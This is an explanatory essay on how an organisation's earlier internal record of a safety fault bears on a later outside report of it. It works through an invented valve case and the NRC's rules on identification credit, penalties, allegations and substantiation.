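# When an earlier internal finding answers a later outside report of the same safety failure

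## What an earlier internal finding can and cannot answer

An organisation accused of a safety failure often replies that it had already found and corrected the problem, a reply referred to here as the prior-finding defence. Nuclear operators, airlines, manufacturers and software companies have given versions of it, as did AI developers in 2025 and 2026. The defence may well be true, but a small invented case shows why that doesn't settle how much of the accusation it answers.

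In March, a chemical plant's inspector logs a faulty valve, and in April a fitter replaces it. In June, a former employee who has never seen the log writes to the regulator that the plant has been running with a faulty valve. The plant replies that it found the valve in March and fixed it in April.

The March entry is an internal finding, meaning the organisation's own record that a deficiency exists. The June letter is an outside report, meaning a claim about a deficiency made by someone the organisation does not direct, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or whistleblower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses roughly similar terms. An earlier edition of one of its inspection manuals reserves the label "licensee-identified" for problems that staff of the licensee (the company holding the licence) found by deliberate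 observation and entered in the corrective action programme. That programme is the formal system in which a nuclear operator records, ranks and resolves its problems. NRC's *What is an Allegation* defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy whose validity has not been established.

Much of the vocabulary below comes from nuclear regulation, so it is fair to ask whether it suits AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear precedents for AI and concluded that the comparison can supply concepts and cautionary lessons even where the two technologies differ greatly. The valve case relies on the comparison only for concepts.

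### Five claims in one letter

The former employee's letter could mean that the valve was faulty, that it is still faulty, that the plant did not know, that the plant's inspections do not work, or that managers kept quiet. Any of these can be true while others are false. This five-part division is the reference's own, not a statute's or an agency's, though regulators separate some of the same things. The US Department of Energy's enforcement policy on classified information, which FindLaw reproduces, lists finding a deficiency, reporting it, analysing its root cause and correcting it as distinct conduct to encourage.

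| Claim in the outside report | In the valve case | What the plant's reply does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The deficiency existed | The valve was faulty | Concedes it |
| The deficiency still exists | The valve, or another like it, is faulty in June | Answers it only if the April repair works |
| The organisation did not know | Nobody at the plant had noticed | Answers it, if the entry really dates from March |
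| Its means of finding problems failed | Inspections at the plant miss faulty valves | Bears on it, as one piece of evidence |
| It hid the problem | Managers knew and kept quiet | Can strengthen it, because the entry proves knowledge |

"We had already found that" confirms that the valve was faulty and the former employee was right, though people tend to hear it as a denial. The fault may also have begun before March, because a log entry records only when somebody noticed it. If the valve had been sticking since the previous autumn, the plant ran with it for months before its inspector wrote anything down. When a reactor's performance has slipped enough to trigger extra inspection, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) requires inspectors to check whether the company's own evaluation covers when the problem arose, when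 someone identified it, how long it lasted and whether there were earlier chances to catch it.

Whether the deficiency still exists depends on the corrective action, meaning the steps an organisation takes to remove a deficiency and stop it recurring. Replacing a faulty valve removes the deficiency but may not stop it recurring. For companies that store spent nuclear fuel, the *Corrective action* section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has separate requirements for the two. These companies must promptly correct any condition that harms quality, and if the condition is significant, they must also determine its cause and prevent a repetition. Under such a rule, replacing the valve might be enough for a trivial fault but not for a dangerous one.

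The cause that matters is the root cause, meaning the underlying fault that produced the deficiency and could produce others like it. NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) gives four tests for a root cause: the problem would not have occurred without it, the problem will not come back once the company corrects it, correcting it also prevents similar problems, and it is specific enough that the company can realistically correct it. Suppose the valve corroded because the purchasing department had ordered the wrong alloy. The faulty purchasing specification is then a root cause. "Corrosion" is not, because a new valve in the same alloy would corrode as well. "Human error" is not either, because it is only a category of causes, and the NRC warns its inspectors to look for this mistake.

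Once the plant knows the root cause, it has to find out how many other valves have corroded, which the NRC calls the extent of condition. It also has to find out whether the same purchasing specification put the wrong alloy into pipes or pumps, which is the extent of cause. The NRC procedure for reactors with declining performance includes an example of a misaligned safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water. That plant's fire protection staff realised that their fire suppression systems used the same method of tagging and alignment, so the same root causes could affect them. The plant changed the fire system's procedure and trained the staff. Nothing had gone wrong with the fire system, and a search limited to misaligned injection equipment would have missed this risk.

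The same procedure has its own valve example, in which a tagging error leaves a valve in the wrong position. The company then discovers that a similar error had happened before and that it had responded only by training the individuals involved. Its new evaluation should explain why that response was inadequate. The earlier finding makes the company's position harder to defend, because the company had notice of the problem and chose too narrow a fix. For the same reason, NRC inspectors must do more than confirm that an evaluation exists and that someone turned it into a plan. They need not redo the analysis, but they must judge whether it was adequate.

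The date of the former employee's information also matters. If they left the plant in February, they cannot have seen the April repair, and the plant's reply probably answers anything they say about the valve's present state. But if they tell the regulator that they heard from colleagues in May that the new valve also sticks, the reply does not address that claim.

The reply works best against the charge of ignorance. A genuine entry from March shows that somebody at the plant knew in March, but that person may have known only that a valve was stiff, not that it was unsafe. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2025) counts a problem as identified only if the person who finds it recognises it as a problem and understands that it needs correcting. An inspector who writes only "valve stiff, lubricated" may therefore not have found the fault at all, and an inspector who does recognise a bad valve does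 not necessarily know about the bad alloy.

Once the plant knows about a failure, it is also answerable for any delay in fixing it. The NRC may impose a separate penalty for each day a violation continues if the company knew of a violation of at least moderate significance and had a clear opportunity to correct it but didn't. The delay in the example is about a month, which may be reasonable for a part that has to be ordered and fitted. If the plant had logged the valve in March and left it in place until the letter arrived in June, it might have been worse off than with no log.

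The March entry is weak evidence that the plant's means of finding problems worked. It shows that the inspection found one fault, but not how many others the same inspector missed. The NRC procedure describes several ways a company can let a problem grow: its staff may fail to recognise it, fail to enter it in the system, misjudge its importance, fail to raise it with management, or leave the repair unfinished. The plant's log and repair rule out most of these for one valve, but none of them for the rest of the plant.

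Judging the whole system takes a much larger sample. NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) requires inspectors to assess the effectiveness of the corrective action programme, taking into account what earlier inspections have documented since the last three-yearly team assessment. A companion inspection procedure extends the review to any process a company uses to address deficiencies in risk-significant equipment or in its compliance with the rules, and the NRC includes long-standing, unresolved problems in that review. One well-handled valve is weak evidence about a system judged on years of records. The June letter to the regulator also belongs in the sample. If the former employee who wrote it had told a supervisor about the valve in January and nothing reached the log until March, the system worked, but late, and the employee's January report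 is the evidence of the delay.

The remaining charge is that the plant hid the failure. The March entry shows that the plant knew about the valve, so it cannot plead ignorance. Whether its silence amounted to concealment depends on whom it had a duty to tell and when. The natural answer to the charge is self-disclosure, which means telling the regulator about one's own violation, whether or not the law requires it. A letter to the regulator in April would have largely answered the charge. Without one, the regulator sees a plant that knew in March but came forward only in June, after someone else had reported the failure.

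The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes this distinction in its policy on companies that audit themselves. Under *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that discovers a violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can have its penalty reduced, and the EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges. The company can lose the protection against a criminal recommendation if its officials conceal or condone the violation. A record that an official knew of the violation, with no disclosure afterward, could be evidence of this.

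### Who is asking

By the time a regulator sets a penalty for the valve, it has normally established that the violation occurred. The remaining questions are largely what the plant knew and what it did about it, so an internal finding matters at this stage. The NRC, for instance, may give a company credit for its efforts to identify a serious violation, and separately considers whether the correction was prompt and comprehensive. If the NRC judges the correction good enough, it normally still issues a notice of violation, but without a fine. A company can then truthfully tell the press that the regulator imposed no penalty, but readers could easily take this to mean that the regulator found nothing wrong.

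A tribunal deciding whether to renew the plant's licence has to consider the next ten or twenty years, and a valve replaced last April is weak evidence about those. It would more naturally want to know whether the plant's methods for finding problems can be relied on to catch faults that nobody has found yet.

Suppose the valve scalded a worker in the last week of March and the worker sues. The court has to decide, among other things, whether the valve was faulty that day. The plant concedes this in its reply. Worse, the log may show that the plant knew of the danger before the injury. The April repair came too late to help this worker.

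People living near the plant learn of the failure from a newspaper in June. They will probably care most about why the information had to come from a former employee. Telling them that the failure was already known inside the plant in March will not reassure them much.

Whether the valve is currently faulty matters most to whoever must decide if the plant can keep running tomorrow. The NRC can demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, when a violation is so significant that the public no longer has adequate protection. An official making that decision needs to know the state of the equipment, not who noticed the fault first.

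Real institutions do not divide these questions so neatly. A court hearing a fraud case will ask whether the organisation hid the failure, and an agency that sets penalties may also issue licences. The practical danger is that an organisation will reuse an answer that satisfied one body when another body is deciding something else.

### The trouble with giving credit

Regulators have a good reason to reward an organisation for finding its own faults. If outsiders could use the March entry only against the plant, its managers would have a reason to want fewer entries. The EPA also argues that government resources are limited and that it cannot achieve universal compliance unless companies also police themselves. It cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which more than half of the respondents said they would expand their environmental auditing in exchange for reduced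 penalties. That figure deserves some discount, since companies that would like lower penalties lose nothing by saying so. In the same survey, more than 90% of the corporate respondents that ran audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. This suggests that fear of inspection was already driving much of the auditing, and the EPA itself says enforcement contributed to the growth of auditing.

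Credit for an earlier finding gives value to a record that the organisation itself writes, dates and keeps. If the plant produces an entry in June that is marked March, an outsider has to decide whether to believe the date. The outsider may be able to check a finding about a valve, because the supplier should have an invoice, the fitter should have a work order, and the old valve may still be in the yard. But a finding about a procedure or software may leave no trace outside the organisation's own systems.

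Some of the measures that encourage self-auditing also make the checking harder. Since 1986 the EPA has not routinely requested companies' audit reports to start enforcement investigations, although it may seek the information it needs when it has independent evidence of a violation. Several states went further, as *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts, and created a privilege for confidential documents from a regular programme of environmental self-audits. Opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain those documents through discovery, when each side can demand the other's papers, or use them as evidence in court. The EPA opposed such laws, partly because they restrict public access to environmental information.

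There is some case for the privilege, since a firm may well look harder for faults when nobody can use the results against it. But if the plant's March entry were in a protected audit file, a neighbour suing over the valve could not demand to see it, and could not learn from the file how many faulty valves the inspector had logged that month.

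## Nuclear penalties: credit for a violation the operator found itself

The NRC's published Enforcement Policy, which governs how the agency responds when companies break its rules, includes a procedure for deciding how much credit an operator gets for finding a violation itself. This identification credit is a reduction in penalty because the organisation made the effort to find the violation. According to the NRC staff paper *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, the policy's first edition, in October 1980, let the agency lower a penalty for self-identification. It also let the agency raise the penalty if the company could have taken effective preventive measures but had not. In 1995 the NRC replaced a longer list of adjustments with the short sequence of questions that its staff still use. The latest revision, announced in the Federal Register (NRC, 2026), is dated 24 February 2026 and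 took effect three days later.

### Who found it

An inspector who writes up a problem at a power reactor must decide who found it. NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0612 Issue Screening* (2026), in force since May 2026, gives three possible answers. "Licensee-identified" has the meaning given earlier, and audits, drills and operators' rounds all count as deliberate observation. A problem is self-revealed if it became obvious through a breakdown, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, an alarm or a large pool of water in an unexpected place. It is NRC-identified if an inspector found it and the licensee either did not know about it or had not documented it in its corrective action programme.

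The difference between finding a problem and stumbling on it can be small. If a test shows that a pump is wearing out but the pump still passes, the licensee counts as having found the problem. If the pump fails, the problem counts as self-revealed, even though the same staff ran the same test.

A problem that the company found first still counts as NRC-identified if an inspector shows that the company characterised or evaluated it inadequately, which limits the prior-finding defence. Suppose a reactor's maintenance staff check for leaks, find a leaking seal, log it as housekeeping and schedule the repair for next year. An inspector then points out that the seal belongs to a pump the plant would need in an emergency. The finding counts as NRC-identified, even though the staff logged the leak first, because they had not understood how serious it was.

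Without a rule like this, a company could log everything in vague terms and then claim each later discovery as its own. But the rule leaves a lot to the inspector's judgment, because almost any evaluation has some flaw and the definition sets no minimum for how serious the inadequacy must be. On a literal reading, an inspector who slightly improved a sound analysis could get credit for the finding. The main safeguard is that managers must review each inspection report for consistency with NRC policy.

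No label exists for a problem that an outsider reported. If a former employee writes to the NRC and an inspector then confirms a fault that is missing from the programme, the fault presumably counts as NRC-identified. If the programme already includes the fault and the company evaluated it properly, the letter should not change the label.

Under the NRC manual, inspectors can also consider corrections that a company made before anybody asked. In the manual's example, a company starts a project to improve its engineering calculations, and two months later an inspector finds errors in a calculation issued a year before the project began. If the inspector believes the project would have prevented those errors, the inspector can conclude that they do not reflect the plant's present performance, though the company must still correct any violation. Inspectors normally treat a failing as current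 only if it occurred within about the last three years, but an older one also counts as current if the company never dealt with the underlying weakness.

### Small violations

The NRC ranks some violations by severity level, from I (serious actual or potential consequences) to IV (more than minor, but with little or no potential to cause harm). For most violations at operating reactors, it instead uses colours, from red (high significance) through yellow and white to green.

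A violation at level IV, or one associated with a green finding, can be treated as a non-cited violation. The inspector records it in a report, but the company receives no notice of violation and need not reply. Such a notice normally requires the company to explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done and will do about it, and when it will fully comply.

The conditions depend on whether the NRC has inspected the company's corrective action programme and found it adequate. A company with an accepted programme must enter the violation in it and restore compliance within a reasonable time, or show evidence of plans to do so. The violation must not be wilful. Outside the colour system, it also must not be a repeat caused by inadequate correction, unless someone other than the NRC identified the repeat.

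A company can meet all of these conditions even if an NRC inspector found the violation. But a company without an accepted programme must have found the violation itself; if the NRC found it, the agency normally issues a notice.

Although the NRC says it wants companies to find their own violations, it has less need to ask who noticed each small fault once it has examined a company's system directly and trusts it. That examination is better evidence that the whole system works than one internal finding, which is weak evidence, as the valve case showed. A company without an accepted programme still has to show its competence with each violation.

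If a company identifies a violation only because something went wrong, and the root cause was obvious or the company had an earlier chance to act, the NRC considers a notice of violation appropriate. The NRC may still leave the violation uncited if the company showed initiative in working out the root cause.

Wilful violations can also go uncited, but only with the approval of the director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement. The company must have found the violation and promptly told the NRC, so recording it in the company's own files is not enough. The person responsible must have been a junior employee acting alone, poor supervision must not have been a cause, and the company must have taken action strong enough to deter others.

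### The penalty, with a base of 100

Fines are for violations higher up the scale. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024. These figures are not a count of fines, because they also include some orders, notices at levels I to III, and notices for white, yellow or red findings. The NRC does not normally consider a fine for a violation it has ranked by colour unless the violation had actual consequences. The penalty procedure therefore matters most for violations that were wilful, obstructed the NRC's oversight or did real harm, and for companies outside the colour system.

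An invented radiography firm can serve as an example. It uses a sealed radioactive source to photograph welds, and the NRC has found a level III violation in how it controls the source. Let the base penalty be 100. (The lowest ordinary penalty was $8,750 when NRC staff drafted the 2026 revision.)

Staff first check whether the violation was wilful and whether the firm has had another escalated action in the past two years, or between its last two inspections if that period is longer. If neither is true, they skip identification credit and judge whether the firm's correction was prompt and comprehensive. Otherwise, they decide whether the firm deserves identification credit before judging the correction. Last, they consider whether the circumstances justify raising or lowering the result.

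| Position of the firm | Correction prompt and comprehensive | Correction inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| No recent escalated action, violation not wilful | 0 | 100 |
| Identification credit considered and given | 0 | 100 |
| Identification credit considered and refused | 100 | 200 |

The top two rows are identical. A firm with a clean recent record and a non-wilful level III violation pays the same whether or not it found the violation itself, so the prior-finding defence saves it nothing. In the remaining cases, identification credit lowers the penalty by 100, whether the correction was good or bad.

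The NRC considers identification credit only when the violation is grave (level I or II), when it is a wilful violation at level III, or when the company has had at least one other escalated action in the period.

By contrast, the NRC always considers how the company corrected the violation. A company whose correction is inadequate always receives at least the base penalty under these rules, however early it found the violation. To earn credit for correction, it must restore safety immediately and then take lasting steps to prevent violations with similar root causes. A company that took no immediate action does not earn the credit, even if its eventual repair is effective. If the company has several sites, the NRC also considers whether it applied the correction wherever the same failure could occur.

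Most disputes about credit for correction are about whether the NRC had to press the company to act. The agency usually offers the company a conference before deciding. If officials at the conference have to outline substantial further areas that need work, the company will probably lose the credit. It can keep the credit if they identify only minor additions. Informal advice from inspectors before the conference should not normally count against the company.

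Finding a violation early has a less obvious benefit in how the NRC counts the two years. If the company found the previous violation, the period starts when the company became aware of it. If the NRC found it, the period starts when the NRC told the company to act. Suppose the radiography firm found its previous violation in January 2024, whereas an inspector would have raised it only in June 2024, and the new violation dates from March 2026. Counting from January, the two years are over and the firm belongs in the top row of the table. Counting from June, they are not. (This assumes that the gap between inspections is shorter than two years.)

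The NRC expects a company seeking identification credit to present information about its efforts to find the violation, and will not open an inquiry to see whether credit is due. This is sensible, since the company has the records, but it also lets the company choose which records the NRC sees first. The NRC has some protection because it may reopen a closed case if somebody deliberately withheld information or gave incomplete information that would have mattered.

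Staff can also use their discretion to raise or lower the table's result, and the NRC may impose a fine where the table gives zero if that is needed to reflect the safety significance of the case.

### What counts as the company's own finding

If the company found the problem before it caused an event, the NRC should normally give credit, even if the company had earlier chances to find it. For example, a company that missed a fault at three audits and caught it at the fourth still normally gets full credit.

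If an event exposed the problem, NRC staff consider how easy the problem was to discover, whether the company was looking for it, how much initiative the company showed afterwards and whether it had missed earlier signs. If a routine check triggered the event, the company should normally get credit because it was looking. An inspection report can therefore label a failed pump test "self-revealed" even if the NRC counts it as the company's own finding when setting a fine.

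A company can receive credit even for a problem the NRC found, provided the company could not reasonably have found it earlier. That often depends on how the inspector found it. If the inspector walked through the plant and saw a valve obviously out of position, or heard a pump making the wrong noise, the company's own staff could have noticed it too.

The harder cases involve what the NRC calls mixed identification, where the agency found some of the violations and the company found others, or where a question from the NRC prompted the company's search. Suppose an inspector asks the radiography firm about one missing radiation survey, and the firm searches its files and finds eleven more. The firm found most of the violations, but it might never have looked if the inspector hadn't asked. Staff therefore have to judge whether they could reasonably have expected the firm to find the violations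 without the NRC's involvement.

The firm has a stronger case for credit if the inspector asked only about one survey on one date than if the inspector said that the survey records looked unreliable, because the narrower question gave it less prompting. Its case is also stronger if it put serious resources into the search or was already pursuing the same concern when the inspector arrived, and weaker if it had dismissed the NRC's analysis. For problems the NRC identified, staff also consider whether the firm would have found them in about the same time without the NRC's involvement.

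Nobody can observe what would have happened without the inspector, and the firm has an interest in saying it was about to look. Plans made before the inspector's question are probably the best evidence. If the firm had already scheduled an audit of its survey records for the following month, that would support its claim much better than a manager's assurance that somebody would have noticed.

Suppose now that the firm found all twelve missing surveys itself over a year. Each time, it carried out the survey and reminded the technician. An inspector then notices that nobody has been responsible for scheduling surveys since a supervisor left. The firm identified every violation and fixed each symptom, but it did not recognise the common root cause. In such a case, the NRC looks at who identified the larger problem. Here that problem is the gap in responsibility, which the inspector found. The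 first missing survey can then count as a missed opportunity to find that gap, though the firm might have expected to cite it in its favour.

A missed opportunity is an earlier warning, audit or similar event that should have led the company to the problem. It might be an NRC or industry notice, a contractor's remark, or a finding at another of the company's sites if the company should reasonably have checked for the same fault elsewhere. Staff consider how closely the warning resembled the violation, what the company did about it, and which level of management saw it or should have. They generally look back two years.

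The NRC does not normally count a warning against a company that considered it properly and took, or planned, reasonable action within a reasonable time. This limit is needed because old audit notes can look like clear warnings in hindsight. The NRC considers whether the information available to the company should reasonably have led it to take action that would have prevented the violation.

Credit for a company's own finding is not supposed to depend on earlier opportunities, but the company can lose that credit if an earlier internal finding counts as a missed opportunity. Applying both rules consistently requires first deciding what the problem is. If it is one missing survey, the firm found it, but if the problem is that nobody schedules surveys, the firm missed it twelve times. Much of the dispute over identification credit is likely to be about how broadly to define the problem, and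 the company will usually want a narrow definition.

The word "problem" evidently caused confusion inside the agency too. One of the July changes in NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) clarifies when the word means an underlying issue and when it means a group of violations that the NRC has combined for enforcement.

### What the 2026 revision changed

The credit rules described so far come from the August 2025 edition. Dorman (2024), the agency's senior official for operations, had already proposed a revision to the commissioners in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded their approval on 18 November 2025, subject to edits. The list of changes in the Federal Register notice does not mention identification credit, but the staff paper lists a clarification of both identification and correction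 credit. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) also lists this change.

The wording comes from a marked-up draft attached to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (Crowell, 2025). The Commission approved the revision subject to edits, so some phrases may differ in the final text. The draft keeps the penalty outcomes in the table above.

The draft's most important change for the prior-finding defence is to the date from which staff judge whether a correction was prompt. Under the August 2025 wording, if a company lost identification credit because the NRC found the problem, staff assessed its correction from when the NRC put it on notice. Under the draft, they should normally count from when the company first became aware of the problem, regardless of who identified it, and the draft expressly includes third parties as well as the company and the NRC.

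Suppose a supervisor at the radiography firm emails the owner in January to say that the source store does not lock properly. The owner does nothing. An inspector finds the faulty lock in June, and the firm repairs it within a week. Because the firm had an escalated action the year before, the NRC considers identification credit, but refuses it because the firm should have acted earlier. If the NRC counts from June, the correction was prompt and the fine is 100. If it counts from January, the correction took five months and the fine could be 200. The firm might argue that it identified the problem itself in the January email. Even if it won that argument, it would pay 100, because the repair was too late to earn correction credit.

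So a firm that replies "we had already found that" may be giving the NRC an earlier starting date. The reply helps if the firm also acted in January.

The other edits are smaller. Mixed identification now requires the violations to be related, meaning that one caused another or that all are directly related to the same event. This should stop a company from improving its score by adding unrelated violations it found. "Underlying cause" replaces "root cause" in several places, as it does in the July 2026 changes to the enforcement manual. When an event exposed the problem, a company can earn credit for working out the extent of the condition as well as its cause. The examples of earlier opportunities to notice a fault now include information from a manufacturer or the industry.

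The draft also has a new section on lost radioactive material, where the penalty depends more directly on whether an outsider found the problem first. If a firm notices that a source is missing and recovers it promptly with little or no risk to the public, staff use the normal procedure, and the fine may be zero. If somebody else discovers the loss, staff will normally consider at least starting from a base penalty, even when the firm recovers the source in good time. They may then reduce the amount to reflect the lower risk. This difference is reasonable because a licensee is supposed to know where its radioactive material is. Failing to notice the loss is part of the failure, and a quick recovery does not undo it. The staff paper reports more than 20 escalated violations involving lost or missing material over five years.

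### When knowing makes it worse

A company that leaves a known violation uncorrected risks daily penalties. The NRC calculates the first day's penalty in the usual way, then adds a daily amount for some or all of the remaining days. If the radiography firm's first-day penalty is 100 and staff add 5 for each of the next 150 days, the total is 850. The daily figure of 5 is invented, because the NRC sets the amount case by case.

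Besides what the company knew, staff weigh the actual consequences, how much management was to blame, whether poor correction let the violation recur, how the company responded once it understood the violation's significance, and how long the violation lasted. They must consult the Commission before proposing a daily penalty, so such a penalty is not routine.

What the company knew can also change how a violation is classified. The NRC treats a violation as wilful if it was deliberate or showed careless disregard for the rules, and in the draft attached to Crowell, wilful violations typically rank at level III or above. Under the same draft, a minor violation stops being minor if the company refuses to correct it within a reasonable time, so that it wilfully continues. A fault too small for an inspection report could therefore become serious enough for the NRC to consider a fine, and an internal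 record of the fault would be good evidence that the company knew about it.

The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report a condition it was unaware of. It normally does cite a company that knew the facts but did not realise it had to report them. An old log entry can therefore be evidence that the company knew enough to be cited, even if it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything.

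The NRC's rules on inaccurate information can leave a company little time to get credit for finding its own error. The agency generally takes no action over the original error if the company finds and corrects it before the agency relies on the information or asks about it. Once the NRC has relied on the information, or somebody has questioned its accuracy, the agency normally takes some enforcement action even if the company corrects the error. If the company finds the error and leaves it uncorrected, the NRC may treat an honest mistake as a more severe matter. In serious cases, where the company's silence casts doubt on its basic trustworthiness, the NRC may modify, suspend or revoke its licence.

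## Nuclear allegations and licence hearings: what an outsider must show about a recorded problem

The NRC considers identification credit only after it has established a violation. Before that, it decides whether to treat a former employee's complaint as an allegation, and the decision can depend on whether the company had already recorded the problem.

NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), usually called Management Directive 8.8, excludes a dozen kinds of complaint from its definition of an allegation. One is a complaint about a matter the licensee has already entered in its corrective action programme, unless the person complaining also asserts that the licensee's follow-up is inadequate.

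Suppose the plant with the faulty valve were nuclear. If the June letter reports only that the valve was faulty, the prior-finding defence works almost automatically, because the March entry means the letter doesn't meet the definition of an allegation. If the letter adds that the new valve sticks too, or that nobody asked why the old one corroded, it is an allegation despite the March entry, because it now challenges the follow-up.

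The NRC's reason is that it relies mainly on the licensee's programme to find and resolve problems. A separate NRC inquiry into every logged fault would mostly repeat that work.

### How much the outsider has to say

The directive is slightly inconsistent about what the outsider must add. The definition requires only an assertion that the follow-up is inadequate, but a footnote requires the person to explain why the licensee did not, or will not, handle the item properly. NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a working guide for staff, adds that specific examples of inadequate correction are preferable. A letter that reads "they logged it and did nothing useful" meets the definition but arguably falls short of the footnote and the manual.

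Because the definition includes the words "will not", the outsider can complain about a repair before it happens, for instance because the plant has ordered another valve in the same alloy. The company benefits because the definition sets no minimum interval between its entry and the outsider's letter, so an entry made the day before the letter arrives seems to count as much as one from March. The company may even have made the entry because the worker who sent the letter had first complained to a supervisor. That worker can usually avoid the exclusion by explaining what was wrong with the supervisor's response.

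The NRC accepts most other concerns more readily. It has no threshold for accepting a concern that meets the definition of an allegation, and staff may not reject one for being vague. If they cannot get more detail, they document the concern anyway and close the file, noting what they would need to know. A precise complaint about a recorded fault may therefore get no file, even though a vague one about an unrecorded fault would. The outsider need not write to the NRC, because staff can recognise an allegation in a newspaper or on social media.

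The NRC treats some claims as allegations regardless of what is in the plant's log. It normally does so for suspected wrongdoing, meaning a wilful violation, even when the licensee's own managers identified it. A claim that workers are afraid to raise safety concerns also counts, although no regulation covers the matter and the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation for it. Such a claim casts doubt on the log, because frightened workers will record fewer faults and the plant will look better than it is.

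### How staff check the company's answer

An NRC employee who receives a complaint should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days. The employee, a supervisor and the coordinator then apply three tests from the NRC manual: whether the complaint asserts an inadequacy or impropriety, whether it concerns something the NRC regulates, and whether the NRC already knows if it is valid. If the answer is unclear, they can take the question to an allegation review board, made up of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other member of the responsible office. If the board cannot decide, it should consult the agency's allegation adviser.

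Staff do not generally discuss a complaint with the licensee, or check whether it is true, before the board has met. To learn by then whether a fault is already recorded in the programme, they presumably rely on inspectors who know the plant.

After accepting an allegation, the NRC often asks the licensee for information, because the company has the staff, equipment and documents. If the company replies that it had already found and fixed the problem, NRC staff check that claim as evidence. The NRC generally avoids asking when the request would reveal who complained or could compromise an investigation. It also avoids asking when the complaint is about the senior managers who would have to answer, or when a government agency supplied the information and objects. An immediate or significant threat to safety can override these limits.

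The NRC expects the company to describe how qualified and independent its reviewers were. If the company interviewed people or examined samples of documents or equipment, it must explain how it chose the number of interviews, what it asked, and why the samples were large enough. It must also report any possible violation it came across during the review.

NRC staff must then verify parts of the company's answer by other means. They can check that the corrective action documents it cites exist and apply to the problem, look at recent inspection results in the same area, ask the company further questions, or inspect the equipment themselves. If the company's review was not thorough, they can ask for another review or take over the inquiry.

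Checking that a document exists and applies is a sensible way to test a prior finding, because a genuine entry may be about corrosion in a different pump and irrelevant to the complaint. But staff need only verify some aspects of the answer, and the directive does not require them to use all four methods. If they only read recent inspection results, they would not detect a backdated entry.

### What the person hears back

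A person whose complaint becomes an allegation normally receives a letter within 30 days that restates the concerns, then an update at least every 180 days if the review is slow. The final letter gives the facts, the company's actions, the NRC's own checks and the NRC's conclusion on each concern. The NRC tells staff to leave out the company's conclusion because a reader could confuse it with the agency's. It also advises against enclosing the company's full reply, which may repeat what individual employees said in interviews. Employees might say less in future interviews if they thought the NRC would pass their comments on.

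Someone who finds the answer inaccurate or insufficient can say so. The board must then meet again, and the NRC normally responds within 30 days. This right is less useful when a security concern is about a weakness that other sites may share, because the letter then repeats the concern but gives no details of the evaluation or the conclusion.

When a complaint falls outside the definition of an allegation, NRC staff usually still respond, but they normally do not explain why it is not an allegation. The reasoning is that the person wants an answer to the concern and has little interest in the NRC's procedures. Staff may explain if the person insists. The manual's sample wording for this explanation includes, as a possible reason, that the NRC already knew about the issue and was completing its own evaluation.

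The public learns even less, because inspection reports do not mention that anyone made an allegation about an issue, and they normally omit minor violations. The NRC also neither confirms nor denies that a particular person complained. These precautions protect people who could lose their jobs, and they are probably justified. But if a company announces that it found a fault itself, a reader cannot use the inspection report to check whether an outsider had complained first.

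### Whether a corrected fault counts as substantiated

An outsider may be right about a fault that the company had already corrected. When NRC staff write to the person who raised a concern, they should give credit for every statement that proved true. In the NRC's allegation database, they mark the concern as substantiated only if they confirmed an impropriety or inadequacy in regulated activities. If the person described a real condition that was not contrary to procedure and did no harm to safety, staff record the concern as unsubstantiated.

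Outside critics suspect the NRC of using repairs made after a complaint as a reason to call the complaint unsubstantiated. The manual acknowledges this perception and guides staff toward treating such repairs as evidence for the complaint. If the company made the repair for nuclear or radiological safety, it probably recognised that something was wrong, and staff would probably mark the complaint as substantiated. A repair made as a precaution or for administrative reasons is weaker evidence.

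The manual's guidance on substantiation does not deal separately with repairs made before the complaint, so the result depends on how the general test applies to exactly what the person claimed. The last column of this table is an inference from that test, not an NRC ruling.

| What the person claims | What the NRC finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The valve was faulty | The plant had logged the fault in its programme | Not an allegation, so neither substantiated nor unsubstantiated |
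| The valve was faulty | The plant had replaced the valve but never logged the fault | Probably substantiated, if the fault mattered to safety |
| The plant's repair was inadequate | The repair was sound | Probably unsubstantiated, with credit in the letter for any true details |
| The plant's repair was inadequate | The new valve is in the same alloy and is corroding | Substantiated |

The first two rows describe the same fault and the same repair. The plant in the second row is worse off only because it did not log the fault, which gives companies a reason to log even problems they can fix in an afternoon.

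An example in the manual supports the view that correcting a problem does not make the complaint wrong. A company investigates a complaint that workers are afraid to speak up. It finds signs of this in one small group, holds a successful team-building session and tells the NRC that the concern is unsubstantiated because no NRC requirement covers the matter. The NRC would still mark the concern as substantiated. NRC staff should use the company's facts and documents but disregard its conclusion.

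### The published counts

The NRC publishes counts of substantiated allegations by site under two different definitions, so joining them into one series would be a mistake. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (CY means calendar year) covers January 2020 to November 2024 and includes any outside allegation in which the agency substantiated at least one concern. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* covers January 2022 to June 2026 and includes only substantiated outside allegations that prompted regulatory action, such as a violation, a finding or an order.

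On the narrower definition, the entries for operating reactor sites total roughly 130 allegations in four and a half years, including 11 at the River Bend plant in Louisiana. One regulatory action can correspond to several allegations about the same matter, so there were probably fewer than 130 separate failures. On the broader definition, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia account for 30 allegations, 28 of them from 2020 to 2022, when at least one of the two was still under construction.

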